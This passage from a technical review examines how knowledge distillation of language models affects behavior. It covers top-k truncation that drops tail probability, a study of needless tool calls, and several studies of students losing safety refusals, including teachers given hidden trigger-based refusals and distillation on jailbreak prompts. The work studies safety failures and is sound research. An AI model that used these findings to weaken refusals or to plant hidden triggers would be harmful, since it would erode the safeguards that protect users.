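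It is a separate question whether the remaining changes favor refusing or complying. In Kaya's tests, halving the rounding error roughly halved the shift, which suggests that closer copies are less prone to large shifts. But distillation also moves the weights, which changes the pattern of the error as well as its size. Running Kaya's comparison on an original model, its rounded copy and its QAD copy would show whether the new pattern still shifts refusals.

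## What is lost when the student sees only the teacher's likeliest tokens

The arguments so far mostly concern students trained on the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but many pipelines keep only the k most probable tokens at each position. The student can then match every training target and still differ from the teacher on the tokens the pipeline dropped. This problem is separate from dilution by averaging, because truncation can remove the training signal that would correct a behavior even when the relevant prompts are common.

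### Why pipelines keep only the top k

Recent models have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so storing a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of space. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, put the full list for Qwen3-8B at 303,872 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 bytes for the 256 most probable tokens. For 0.3 billion tokens, the amount that Xin and colleagues used for one model, the full lists would fill about 91 terabytes and the top 256 about half a terabyte. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) also gives the difficulty of storing and transferring full lists as the reason for truncating them.

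On-policy distillation cannot store the teacher's probabilities in advance, because the student keeps generating new text, but it still has to hold them in memory and often send them between machines. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports that memory use grows in proportion to k, the number of likeliest tokens kept, while the share of probability those tokens cover soon levels off. Its experiments therefore used k = 16. Khanbayov and Kurban collected other published values, which range from 10 to 128.

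### What renormalization leaves free

The retained probabilities no longer add up to 1, so pipelines commonly rescale both models' probabilities until they do (renormalization) before computing the divergence. Rescaling preserves the ratios among the retained tokens but discards the tail mass, the total probability of all other tokens.

Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, of which the pipeline keeps four:

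| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Four retained tokens | 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 |
| The same, renormalized | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Tail mass (eight other tokens) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The student's tail mass is three times the teacher's, yet the truncated loss is zero. The KL over all twelve tokens is 0.335 nats.

The same thing could happen to a refusal. In the earlier example, the teacher opened its reply to a harmful request with "I" (0.90), "Sorry" (0.09) or "Sure" (0.01). If the pipeline kept only "I" and "Sorry", a student that opened with "I" (0.60), "Sorry" (0.06) or "Sure" (0.34) would have zero loss, because "I" is still ten times as likely as "Sorry".

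A standard identity separates what the truncated loss includes from what it omits. Let m be a model's tail mass, and let the subscripts R and T mark probabilities renormalized within the retained tokens and within the tail:

$$D(P\|Q)=\underbrace{(1-m_P)\ln\frac{1-m_P}{1-m_Q}+m_P\ln\frac{m_P}{m_Q}}_{\text{size of the tail}}+\underbrace{(1-m_P)\,D(P_R\|Q_R)}_{\text{retained tokens}}+\underbrace{m_P\,D(P_T\|Q_T)}_{\text{contents of the tail}}$$

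Truncation with renormalization trains only on D(P<sub>R</sub>‖Q<sub>R</sub>). In the twelve-token example, the whole 0.335 nats comes from the size of the tail.

The gradient has the same gap. With the full vocabulary, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is Q − P. When only the likeliest tokens are retained, it is Q<sub>R</sub> − P<sub>R</sub> for a retained token and zero for any other. Lowering all the retained scores by the same amount increases the tail mass but leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Khanbayov and Kurban proved the corresponding result for the student's final internal state, from which it computes the scores. They also checked it on Qwen3 models, where the part of the gradient that should vanish was about 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, which is rounding error.

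Under this result, tail mass can still rise or fall, because all positions share the same weights and training on one position can move the tail mass at another in either direction. But once the tail mass has moved away from the teacher's level, the truncated loss does nothing to return it. The proof covers sets of tokens chosen by the teacher, including any list stored in advance.

### How far the tail drifts

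Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B with k = 256 and compared the student with one trained on the full vocabulary. Both students started with a tail mass of about 5.0 percent. After 500 training steps, the averages over six runs were as follows:

| Training loss | Teacher's tail mass (%) | Student, top 256 (%) | Student, full vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 2.2 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
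| Distillation plus predicting the actual text | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

When trained with distillation alone, the student that saw only the teacher's likeliest tokens moved away from the teacher and was still doing so when training ended. Adding the ordinary next-token loss, as many pipelines do, removed most but not all of the difference between the two students.

The extra probability went mainly to common word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which often fall just outside the top 256. Nothing suggests that it went to dangerous replies in particular. Raising k also narrowed the average gap between the two models' tail masses, from 27.9 points at k = 16 to 5.7 at k = 256 and 0.5 at k = 4,096, though partly because the teacher's own tail mass is smaller when k is large.

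In Khanbayov and Kurban's measurements, the choice of teacher and student mattered more than k. At k = 64, the KL on new text ranged from 0.430 nats for a 1.7-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-8B to 0.825 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student of the same teacher. Raising k to 1,024 reduced the higher figure only to 0.731. When the student was the same model as the teacher, the KL at k = 64 was 0.0013 nats. QAD students also start close to their teachers, so truncation would probably do them little harm.

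These were off-policy runs. In an on-policy comparison with k = 100, Khanbayov and Kurban divided positions by how uncertain the teacher was. Truncation raised the KL from 0.418 to 0.451 nats where the teacher was fairly certain, and from 0.59 to 4.03 nats where it was uncertain. A firm refusal belongs to the group with the smaller increase, but these averages could hide an error on one important token.

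### The missing tool-call token

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) describe such a token in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B student to decide when to call a tool, such as a program that looks up flight prices, and when to answer directly. The student had two teachers, both made from the same base model. One supervised the examples that needed a tool call, and the other supervised those that needed a direct answer. Training was mostly on-policy and used the supervising teacher's top 32 tokens, with their probabilities renormalized.

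In this model, a single special token opens a tool call. Shen and colleagues measured the probability and rank the teachers gave this token at the start of the reply, on 500 prompts that needed a tool and 500 that needed a direct answer. The tool teacher ranked it first on every prompt that needed a tool. On the direct-answer prompts, the answer teacher gave it an average probability of about 6 in 100 million and a median rank of around 236. The answer teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of the probability but included the tool-call token on only two of the 500 prompts (0.4 percent). Even the top 256 included it on only 52.2 percent.

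The omission matters because this teacher gave the token almost no probability, while the student gave it 9.3 percent on average even when it went on to answer directly, and 70.2 percent when it wrongly called a tool. A loss over the full vocabulary would have pushed that probability down, but with only the top 32 tokens the push was about 20,000 times weaker and practically zero. The student therefore learned from one teacher to call tools and got almost no direct correction from the other when it called them needlessly.

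To test whether the omission caused unnecessary calls, Shen and colleagues added the missing token, with the teacher's exact score for it, to the top 32. One group of students got this correction only at the first position of a direct answer, and another group got it at every position. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Unnecessary call at the start | Unnecessary call later in the reply | All unnecessary calls | Required calls made |
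|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 32 only | 13.42 | 0.78 | 14.20 | 91.45 |
| Token restored at the first position | 3.07 | 10.42 | 13.48 | 91.47 |
| Token restored at every position | 3.08 | 0.65 | 3.73 | 79.07 |

Restoring the tool-call token to the teacher's list at the first position taught the student not to open with a tool call. The token was still missing from the list at later positions, so nothing discouraged the student from writing a few words and then calling the tool, and most of the unnecessary calls moved to those positions. Restoring the token at every position removed the unnecessary calls both at the start of the response and after it.

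Shen and colleagues also tried adding an unrelated token with about the same teacher probability. Unnecessary calls fell only to 13.25 percent, so the improvement did not come from the longer list. Penalizing the tool-call token directly, at one fixed strength, reduced them only to 12.93 percent.

However, the full correction also reduced the share of required tool calls that students made by 12.4 percentage points, and it reduced the share of long test dialogues they completed without error from 7.0 to 3.4 percent. Their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart barely improved, from 0.969 to 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the change came from students calling tools less often in general. The equivalent for refusals would be a student that complies with fewer harmful requests because it refuses more requests of every kind.

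The experiment is good evidence that one missing token can change how a student behaves, at least in this setup. Shen and colleagues did not train a student on the full vocabulary, so they cannot say how many unnecessary calls would have remained without truncation. They found a stronger form of the same omission with Llama-3.1-8B models, where the token that opens a tool call was absent from the answer teacher's top 256 on all 500 prompts.

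### Ways to restore the correction

The simplest remedy is to treat all tokens outside the top k as one extra token whose probability is their total, the tail mass. This needs no extra information from the teacher, because the tail mass is 1 minus the sum of the retained probabilities. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) adds this token to a reverse KL loss. In a forward KL loss, the token would restore the "size of the tail" term in the identity above, so only the division of probability among the tail tokens would remain unsupervised.

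Huang and Wei also explain why renormalized training tends to raise the student's tail mass. Training lowers the scores of retained tokens that the student overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates by the same total amount. But the overrated tokens often have most of the student's probability, so lowering their scores removes more probability than raising the others adds, and the difference goes to the tail. A student that samples more tokens from the tail generates text on which the teacher is uncertain, and the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable.

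In their worst case, the student's tail mass rose to about 60 percent. With the tail token it stayed near zero. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with k = 16:

| Student | Teacher | Renormalized top 16 | With tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.2 | 44.6 |

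The gains shrank when k was larger or the student was already close to its teacher in ability.

A tail token would probably have helped in the tool-call experiment too, although Shen and colleagues did not try one. With forward KL, the downward push on the score of an omitted token v is

$$Q(v)\left(1-\frac{m_P}{m_Q}\right)$$

The answer teacher gave a total probability of about 0.0001 to its tail, the tokens outside its likeliest ones. If the student gives the tool-call token in that tail a probability of 0.093, the student's total for the tail is at least 0.093, and the downward push on the tool-call token is about 0.093. Training on the full vocabulary would give practically the same push.

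This works because the teacher had almost no tail mass. Suppose instead that both tails hold 5 percent of the probability, but the teacher's is all on harmless synonyms and the student's is all on a word that opens a harmful reply. The totals match, so the tail token provides no correction.

**Renormalizing only the teacher.** *Let the Data Decide* rescales the teacher's retained probabilities to sum to one but leaves the student's spread over the full vocabulary. The loss then equals the truncated loss plus −ln(1 − m<sub>Q</sub>), where m<sub>Q</sub> is the total probability the student gives to omitted tokens. The added term is smallest when m<sub>Q</sub> is zero, so it pushes down every omitted token, including one that would start a needless tool call. But it pushes their total probability below the teacher's, so the student may also lose rare outputs worth keeping.

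Shen and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's top 32 tokens combined with the student's own top 32. A token that the student overrates enough to affect its behavior is likely to be on the student's list, so nobody has to know in advance which tokens matter. In every case they checked, the combined list at the start of a direct answer included the tool-call token. The combined list averaged 39 tokens in training because the two lists mostly overlap. Training steps took 16 percent longer.

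Unnecessary calls fell from 14.2 to 7.4 percent, while students made 87.0 percent of required calls. This is a better balance than restoring the one token everywhere, though the share of long dialogues completed without error still fell from 7.0 to 4.1 percent. With Llama, unnecessary calls fell from 28.8 to 11.1 percent. The method requires a teacher that can score tokens on request, so a list stored before training is not enough. It also leaves some drift. In one comparison with k = 10, Khanbayov and Kurban measured a tail-mass gap of 20.0 points with a combined list and 32.7 with the teacher's list alone.

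A language model computes its scores for all tokens by multiplying its final hidden state, a single vector, by a fixed matrix, so storing the teacher's vector at each position is enough to rebuild its full distribution during training. For Qwen3-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes, about 1/37 of the space needed for the full distribution but five times that needed for the top 256 tokens. Recovering the same information from token probabilities would require at least 4,097 of them per position, and the pipelines that Khanbayov and Kurban surveyed keep far fewer.

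They note that developers, including DeepSeek for its V4 model, already train students from the teacher's stored hidden states. In their Llama test, a student trained this way reached a perplexity of 11.656, almost the same as with the teacher running alongside (11.653) and better than with only the teacher's 256 likeliest tokens (12.150). The method requires access to the teacher's weights, which a company compressing its own model has but someone distilling a model through a commercial interface does not.

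### Studies that find truncation harmless

Khanbayov and Kurban list five studies that found truncation harmless or even helpful. In one, by Ryskulov and colleagues (2026), students trained on the teacher's stored top 100 tokens reached nearly the same training loss as students trained with the teacher running alongside. Khanbayov and Kurban accept the result but point out that matching a truncated loss is different from matching the full distribution. As evidence that truncation does harm, they cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who measured a penalty of 0.11 nats at k = 128.

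Some of their own results also favor truncation. On two pairs of Qwen3 models, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens predicted new text slightly better than students trained on the full vocabulary (perplexities of 18.34 versus 18.62 for one pair and 13.75 versus 13.88 for the other). At a typical position, tokens outside the top 1,024 held only about 0.05 percent of these teachers' probability. Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted that truncation would help most where a teacher's ranking of improbable tokens was least consistent. That might have explained why studies disagree, but their experiments contradicted it. In all three settings they tried, a larger k brought the student closer to the teacher, although going beyond 1,024 improved the KL by less than 1 percent.

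Truncation can even strengthen the transfer of a broad preference. Tang and colleagues trained a small model to favor bears, then distilled it on ordinary text with different values of k. The preference transferred most strongly when they kept only 5 to 30 tokens. Bear-related words appeared in the teacher's top 10 more than a hundred times as often after its training as before, so a short list concentrated the loss on them. Tang and colleagues did not renormalize, so the zero-gradient result does not apply to their loss.

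These findings are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues. A short list of the teacher's likeliest tokens is enough to teach general skill and preferences that show up in likely words. But it can omit tokens the teacher would almost never write, and the student then gets no direct signal to avoid them. Average scores may not reveal the omission. Shen and colleagues' top-32 student chose correctly between calling and answering 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a model trained on written examples of both kinds, even though the student made far more unnecessary calls.

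### Whether refusals depend on omitted tokens

In a refusal, as in a tool-call decision, a few early tokens can determine the rest of the reply. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model with a copy prompted to be safer. The tokens with the largest divergence were mostly ones that open a compliant reply. A student learning to refuse therefore especially needs correction on those tokens.

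The imbalance in the tool-call experiment could also arise with a single teacher. On ordinary prompts, the teacher's top tokens include "Sure" and "Here", and the student learns to use them. If those words fall outside the top k on harmful prompts, the student gets no direct signal to avoid them there. The first-position experiment suggests that correcting only the opening word may not be enough, since a student could begin with an apology and then comply.

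The effect is probably smaller for harmful requests, though, because chat models often give compliant replies a noticeable probability, while the tool-call token was extremely improbable under the answer teacher. Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues suggests that, for many harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers have a combined probability of at least 1 in 10,000. If the top 32 tokens hold 99.99 percent of the probability at the first position, the omitted tokens together hold only 1 in 10,000. Any probability of a harmful answer beyond that must come from answers that open with retained tokens, which the truncated loss does compare. If the teacher refuses more firmly, the words that open a compliant reply are more likely to be omitted.

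The nearest experiment on refusals is by Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They fine-tuned three chat models on a useful task mixed with harmful examples, which made them comply with about 60 percent of harmful requests. They then distilled the original model's responses to harmful prompts back into each damaged one, using the top 50 tokens and a single token for the tail. With the task of writing database queries and the models' usual chat format throughout, compliance changed as follows:

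| Model | Original (%) | Damaged (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 |

When Guo and colleagues switched the repaired Llama-2 to a minimal prompt format, it complied with 19.7 percent of requests. Its teacher, the original Llama-2, complied with 18.6 percent in that format, so most of this weakness was already in the teacher.

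Fifty tokens and a tail total are therefore enough to restore most refusals when the training data includes harmful prompts. But Guo and colleagues did not report results for other values of k or without the tail token, so we can't tell from their work whether ordinary renormalized truncation would have done worse.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether truncation weakens refusals. As a first check that requires no training, developers could run the teacher on a few hundred harmful prompts, count how often the words that open a compliant reply fall outside its top k, and measure how much probability the student gives those words.

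## Whether refusals survive distillation on ordinary prompts

Developers often distill chat models on everyday instructions, with few or no harmful requests in the data. Several groups have measured how this affects refusals, and some found that the student models complied with many more harmful requests afterwards. But most of these students were trained partly or wholly on written answers, so the results don't necessarily show that matching the teacher's probabilities weakens refusals.

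### Forgetting and failing to inherit

A distilled student may comply with a harmful request that its teacher refuses. If the student refused that request before distillation, it has forgotten a refusal, which means that training damaged a behavior it already had. If it also complied before distillation, it has failed to inherit the refusal, because training carried over too little of the teacher's behavior.

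A student model can forget refusals it already has or fail to learn its teacher's, depending on which refusals it starts with. A quantized copy trained by QAD starts with most of its teacher's refusals, so it can forget them but has few left to learn. A model with no safety training can only fail to learn them. A small chat model trained to imitate a larger one can fail in both ways.

The hidden refusals that Mansurov and colleagues planted in their teachers are the clearest test of inheritance, because the students almost never refused triggered prompts before distillation. Transfer varied widely among the four triggers, which the averages obscure. It was strongest when the trigger consisted of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". After matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions, students of the teacher's size refused 69.0 percent (Qwen) and 85.5 percent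 (Gemma) of prompts with this trigger, and smaller students refused 19.0 and 56.5 percent. Students that copied the teacher's written answers refused at most 3.0 percent, even with this trigger.

Common words probably help because they appear separately in the transfer data, and each appearance slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities. The same effect could help real refusals survive, although judging whether a request is dangerous is much harder than recognizing a fixed set of words.

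### Everyday instructions in two formats

Budathoki and colleagues tested whether chat models that already refused most harmful requests would forget to do so after distillation on ordinary prompts. The students had 2 to 3 billion parameters, and their teachers were models from the same families with 7 to 9 billion. They trained the students on about 11,400 everyday instructions from the Dolly dataset, with answers written by people. Half of the loss was forward KL from the teacher, and half was cross-entropy on the written answers.

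They trained each student in two formats, or templates. The chat template wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking. The plain template omits the markers and uses headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". In the main tests, every student received its requests in the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher. The figures are percentages of harmful requests with which the student complied:

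| Student and test | Before | Plain, fine-tuned | Plain, distilled | Chat, fine-tuned | Chat, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 or 17.8 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
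| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

(The study gives two figures for Gemma's plain fine-tuning on SORRY-Bench. The higher one is identical to a Llama result in the same table, so it may be a copying error.)

Distillation in the chat template made all three students less safe on both tests, in two cases by a factor of about three. On AdvBench, where the requests are more blatant, the students still complied with only 4 to 6 percent of them.

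Fine-tuning without a teacher often harmed refusals as much as distillation did. For Qwen, the two methods differed by at most about one point. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning in the chat template was slightly worse than distillation. Distillation was much worse than fine-tuning only for Llama on HarmBench, where the extra loss was about 17 points in either template.

Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from further training on the Dolly instructions, with or without a teacher. Quantization-aware training similarly undid skills learned late in training. Dolly's instructions are harmless, so its answers give a student many examples of complying but no examples of refusing a dangerous request.

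### How much of the loss comes from KL

Llama's extra 17 points on HarmBench are the main evidence that the KL half of the loss does damage of its own. Other runs make that result look unusual. In an appendix, Budathoki and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL, or with both together:

| Llama 3B on HarmBench | Plain template | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without a teacher | 12.2 | 22.5 |
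| Distilled, forward KL | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Distilled, reverse KL | 12.6 | 26.6 |
| Distilled, forward and reverse KL | 12.5 | 26.4 |

The student trained with reverse KL was only 0.4 points worse than the fine-tuned student in the plain template and 4 points worse in the chat template. The combined loss gave nearly the same results even though it includes forward KL, so forward KL does not always make the student much worse.

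Budathoki and colleagues also used forward KL to train students on mixtures of the two templates. Llama complied with 23.1 percent of HarmBench requests when half of the training examples used the chat template, and with 24.5 percent when 80 percent did. Both figures are lower than with either template alone, but if the template had a steady effect, they would fall in between. The study does not report repeated training runs for HarmBench, so the higher forward-KL figures for the single templates may partly reflect chance variation between runs.

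Gemma's results suggest that KL can even protect refusals slightly. In the chat template, the SORRY-Bench rate was 41.3 percent with reverse KL, 51.4 with forward KL and 53.2 with fine-tuning. *SafeSteer* (2026), which presents an on-policy safety distillation method, also found that students learned refusals better with reverse KL than with forward KL. Budathoki and colleagues don't mention dropping cross-entropy from the appendix runs, so it isn't clear that any of their students learned from KL alone.

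The teacher may also have been unsafe. One of the paper's tables describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and the scores are consistent with this. The Llama teacher scored 30.4 on instruction-following tests, compared with 20.2 for the released model and 30.3 for a version fine-tuned in the chat template. Fine-tuning the larger Gemma in that template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1 to 46.4 percent. If that model was the teacher, a student at 51.4 percent had mostly matched it, and most of the loss of safety would have happened during fine-tuning, before distillation began.

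Students can acquire a teacher's faults through harmless data, as König and colleagues showed with weakened refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that training on correct answers to science questions moved students toward their teacher's willingness to accept harm in workplace decisions, but did not consistently make them more compliant with harmful requests. Llama's loss of refusals needs an explanation other than inheritance from its teacher, because even the fine-tuned version of that teacher complied with only 15.7 percent of HarmBench requests, far fewer than the student did.

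Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and the student different templates. For Gemma, the SORRY-Bench rates were:

| | Teacher in plain template | Teacher in chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Student in plain template | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| Student in chat template | 18.3 | 51.4 |

The study concludes that the student's template matters most, but the table shows that neither template had much effect alone. The lower-left result is the most informative. Half of that student's loss still came from Dolly's answers in the chat template, and the same training without a teacher had taken Gemma to 53.2 percent. The KL half of the loss may have prevented nearly all of the damage by pulling the student toward a teacher that behaved safely in the plain template, or the mismatched targets may have kept the student from learning much. Instruction-following scores would help to decide between these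 explanations, but the study doesn't give them for these students.

### Damage that the usual test misses

Because the plain template did less harm, Budathoki and colleagues suggest training the student with it and then deploying the student with the chat template. However, the plain template improved usefulness less. Gemma's instruction-following score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with the plain template and to 30.2 with the chat template. A half-and-half mixture reached 29.6, but it also caused about two thirds of the chat template's damage on SORRY-Bench (38.9 percent).

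The plain template also did not preserve refusals everywhere. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students in the plain template as well, those trained in it complied much more often than before distillation:

| SORRY-Bench requests in the plain template | Before | Distilled in plain template | Distilled in chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
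| Qwen 3B | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

Training in the plain template therefore left much of the damage in a format the standard test doesn't use. This might be acceptable for a company that controls the format of every request, but not for anyone who releases a model's weights, since users can then choose the format.

The students' internal activations are consistent with most of these results. Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts and compared it with the same direction before distillation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75 for students trained in the chat template and 0.97 to 0.99 for those trained in the plain template. Adding the original direction back to the plain-template students reduced their compliance on 40 harmful prompts from 7.5–15 percent to 0–5 percent.

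Llama is again the exception. Its plain-template student scored 0.97 and separated the two kinds of prompt as well as before, yet its HarmBench rate more than doubled. Either this measure failed to detect a real loss, or the HarmBench rate overstates the loss.

### Copied medical answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, collected 25,000 benign answers from a teacher, the medical model Meditron-7B, and trained a student, an untuned Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, on those answers alone. On 50 harmful medical prompts, a judge model marked 43 of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 33 of the teacher's and 23 of the original Llama's. On 5,000 machine-written variants of the prompts, the unsafe shares were 65.3 percent for the student, 48.9 percent for the teacher and 47.7 percent for the original Llama.

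The student became less safe than both models, so the totals alone don't show how much it forgot and how much it failed to inherit. Jahan and Sun also report how often each pair of models received the same verdict, and those counts are enough to work out the answer for the 50 prompts:

| Whose answers were safe before distillation | Prompts | Student's answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both the teacher's and the original Llama's | 14 | 8 |
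| Only the teacher's | 3 | 2 |
| Only the original Llama's | 13 | 13 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |

The teacher answered 17 prompts safely, and the student answered ten of those unsafely. The original Llama had answered eight of the ten safely, so on those the student lost safe behavior it had before distillation. On the other two, it failed to learn safe behavior from the teacher. The student also became unsafe on all 13 prompts that the original Llama had answered safely and the teacher had answered unsafely. Close imitation of the teacher would produce this result, but so would a general loss of caution.

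Much of the student's drop in safe responses did not come from fewer refusals. The original Llama gave a substantive answer to 78 percent of the 50 prompts, so it refused at most 11, but the judge rated 27 of its responses safe. At least 16 of those were therefore harmless answers to harmful questions. Medical training may have made the student better at answering as well as less likely to refuse.

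The labels also call for some caution, because Jahan and Sun report that the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of the prompts, yet the judge marked 66 percent of its answers as unsafe. The student was also not a close copy of the teacher. On benign medical questions, its answers were less similar in meaning to the teacher's (0.42, by one measure) than the original Llama's were (0.50). The study is decent evidence that fine-tuning on harmless expert answers can reduce safety, but it provides little evidence about a student that matches its teacher well.

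### Training on the teacher's refusals

Students can forget refusals even when the training data consists of a safe teacher's answers to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models to reproduce its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, where the teacher gave an unsafe answer to 3.1 percent:

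| Student | Before (%) | Trained on all answers (%) | Trained on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma's increase of 16.6 points persisted across training runs with other random seeds (an average of 19.7 percent), as did Qwen's smaller increase. Llama's increase was indistinguishable from zero.

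Zhang and colleagues partly blame what they call boundary answers, which engage with a sensitive topic without becoming harmful, such as a discussion of a controversial historical event or a careful reply to an unsafe role-play. A judge model classed 33.1 percent of the teacher's answers as boundary answers and 57.2 percent as simple refusals. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, but Gemma was still 7 points worse. The cleaned set had only about 16,000 examples, so some of the improvement may come from training less.

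The effect of boundary answers makes sense if the first few words of a response largely determine whether a model refuses. A boundary answer begins much like a helpful one, so a student that copies it learns to start answering but may not learn what kept the teacher's answer safe. The teacher's probabilities might have shown how close it came to refusing, but they are not available for o1-mini.

Some of the rise in unsafe replies came from improved fluency rather than lost refusals. Before training, Qwen gave invalid replies to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts, mostly text that made no sense or missed the point. Training made its Swahili more fluent, and the share of unsafe replies rose as the share of invalid ones fell. Training also affected more than refusals, since all three students lost 5 to 8 points on a test of school mathematics. Removing the boundary answers did little to prevent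 this loss.

Zhang and colleagues could not compare copying a teacher's answers with matching its probabilities, but they describe an anonymous 2025 manuscript, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, that did. It reportedly found that matching probabilities damaged safety about 50 percent more than copying answers did. In Mansurov and colleagues' study, however, students inherited refusals almost only through probabilities. Both results could be true, since a stronger signal would move the student further toward its teacher and further from what it knew before.

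### The teacher–student gap in deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is meant to teach a student model why it should refuse. Developers give a reasoning model, the teacher, a prompt and a written safety policy, and it works through the policy before answering. They filter out bad answers, remove the policy from the prompt and train the student on the remaining reasoning and answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) did this with seven teachers, six students and about 41,000 prompts, most of them harmful.

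The table shows how often three of the students gave an unsafe answer on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The R1 teachers are reasoning models that DeepSeek made by distillation:

| Teacher | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 24.9 | 25.8 | 29.7 |
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 12.7 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 8.9 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
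| R1 Qwen 14B | 35.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 28.1 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 20.4 | 57.5 | 44.4 |
| R1 Llama 70B | 45.0 | 14.0 | 19.8 |

For the five students with a published starting rate, unsafe answers became less common in 29 of 35 student-teacher pairings, but the effect depended heavily on which teacher trained which student. The 70-billion-parameter teacher nearly doubled the Llama student's rate of unsafe answers and almost halved the smaller Qwen's, while QwQ lowered the Llama student's rate and raised the smaller Qwen's. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, since sampling twice from the Llama student before distillation gave rates of 24.9 and 20.7 percent.

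Larger teachers were safer on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students, so a teacher's own refusal rate is a poor guide to how well its written reasoning will teach refusal. Some students' low rates of unsafe answers may also reflect lost ability. With the smallest teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student gave few unsafe answers but solved only 44.2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.1 percent when R1 Qwen 32B was the teacher.

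Pathmanathan and Huang found signs that many of the remaining unsafe answers came from the student's behavior before training. When a trained student answered the same prompt eight times, many prompts that had drawn one unsafe answer drew mostly safe ones. The unsafe answers were also closer, by KL divergence, to what the untrained student would have written. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had internal representations least like the untrained student's cut unsafe answers by about a third on average, but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary tests. These students had learned to reason about safety but kept some of their old behavior, which is a failure to inherit the teacher's. Llama's worst unsafe rates were well above its rate before training, so they must also reflect forgetting.

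### What small students trained with adapters can show

The experiments differ in what the student learned from and in how many harmful prompts it saw:

| Study | Training signal | Harmful prompts in the data | Failure measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | Probabilities and written answers | None | Forgetting |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities or written answers, compared | None with the trigger | Failing to inherit |
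| Jahan and Sun | Written answers | None | Mostly forgetting |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written answers | Nearly all | Forgetting |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Written reasoning and answers | Most | Both |

For real refusals, forgetting is the better supported of the two failures. It appeared in several model families, with both harmless and harmful training prompts, and with different judges. But all the students that forgot had learned at least partly from written text. The one study that isolates the effect of training on probabilities used an artificial refusal that its students had never had, so it cannot show whether KL training makes a model forget.

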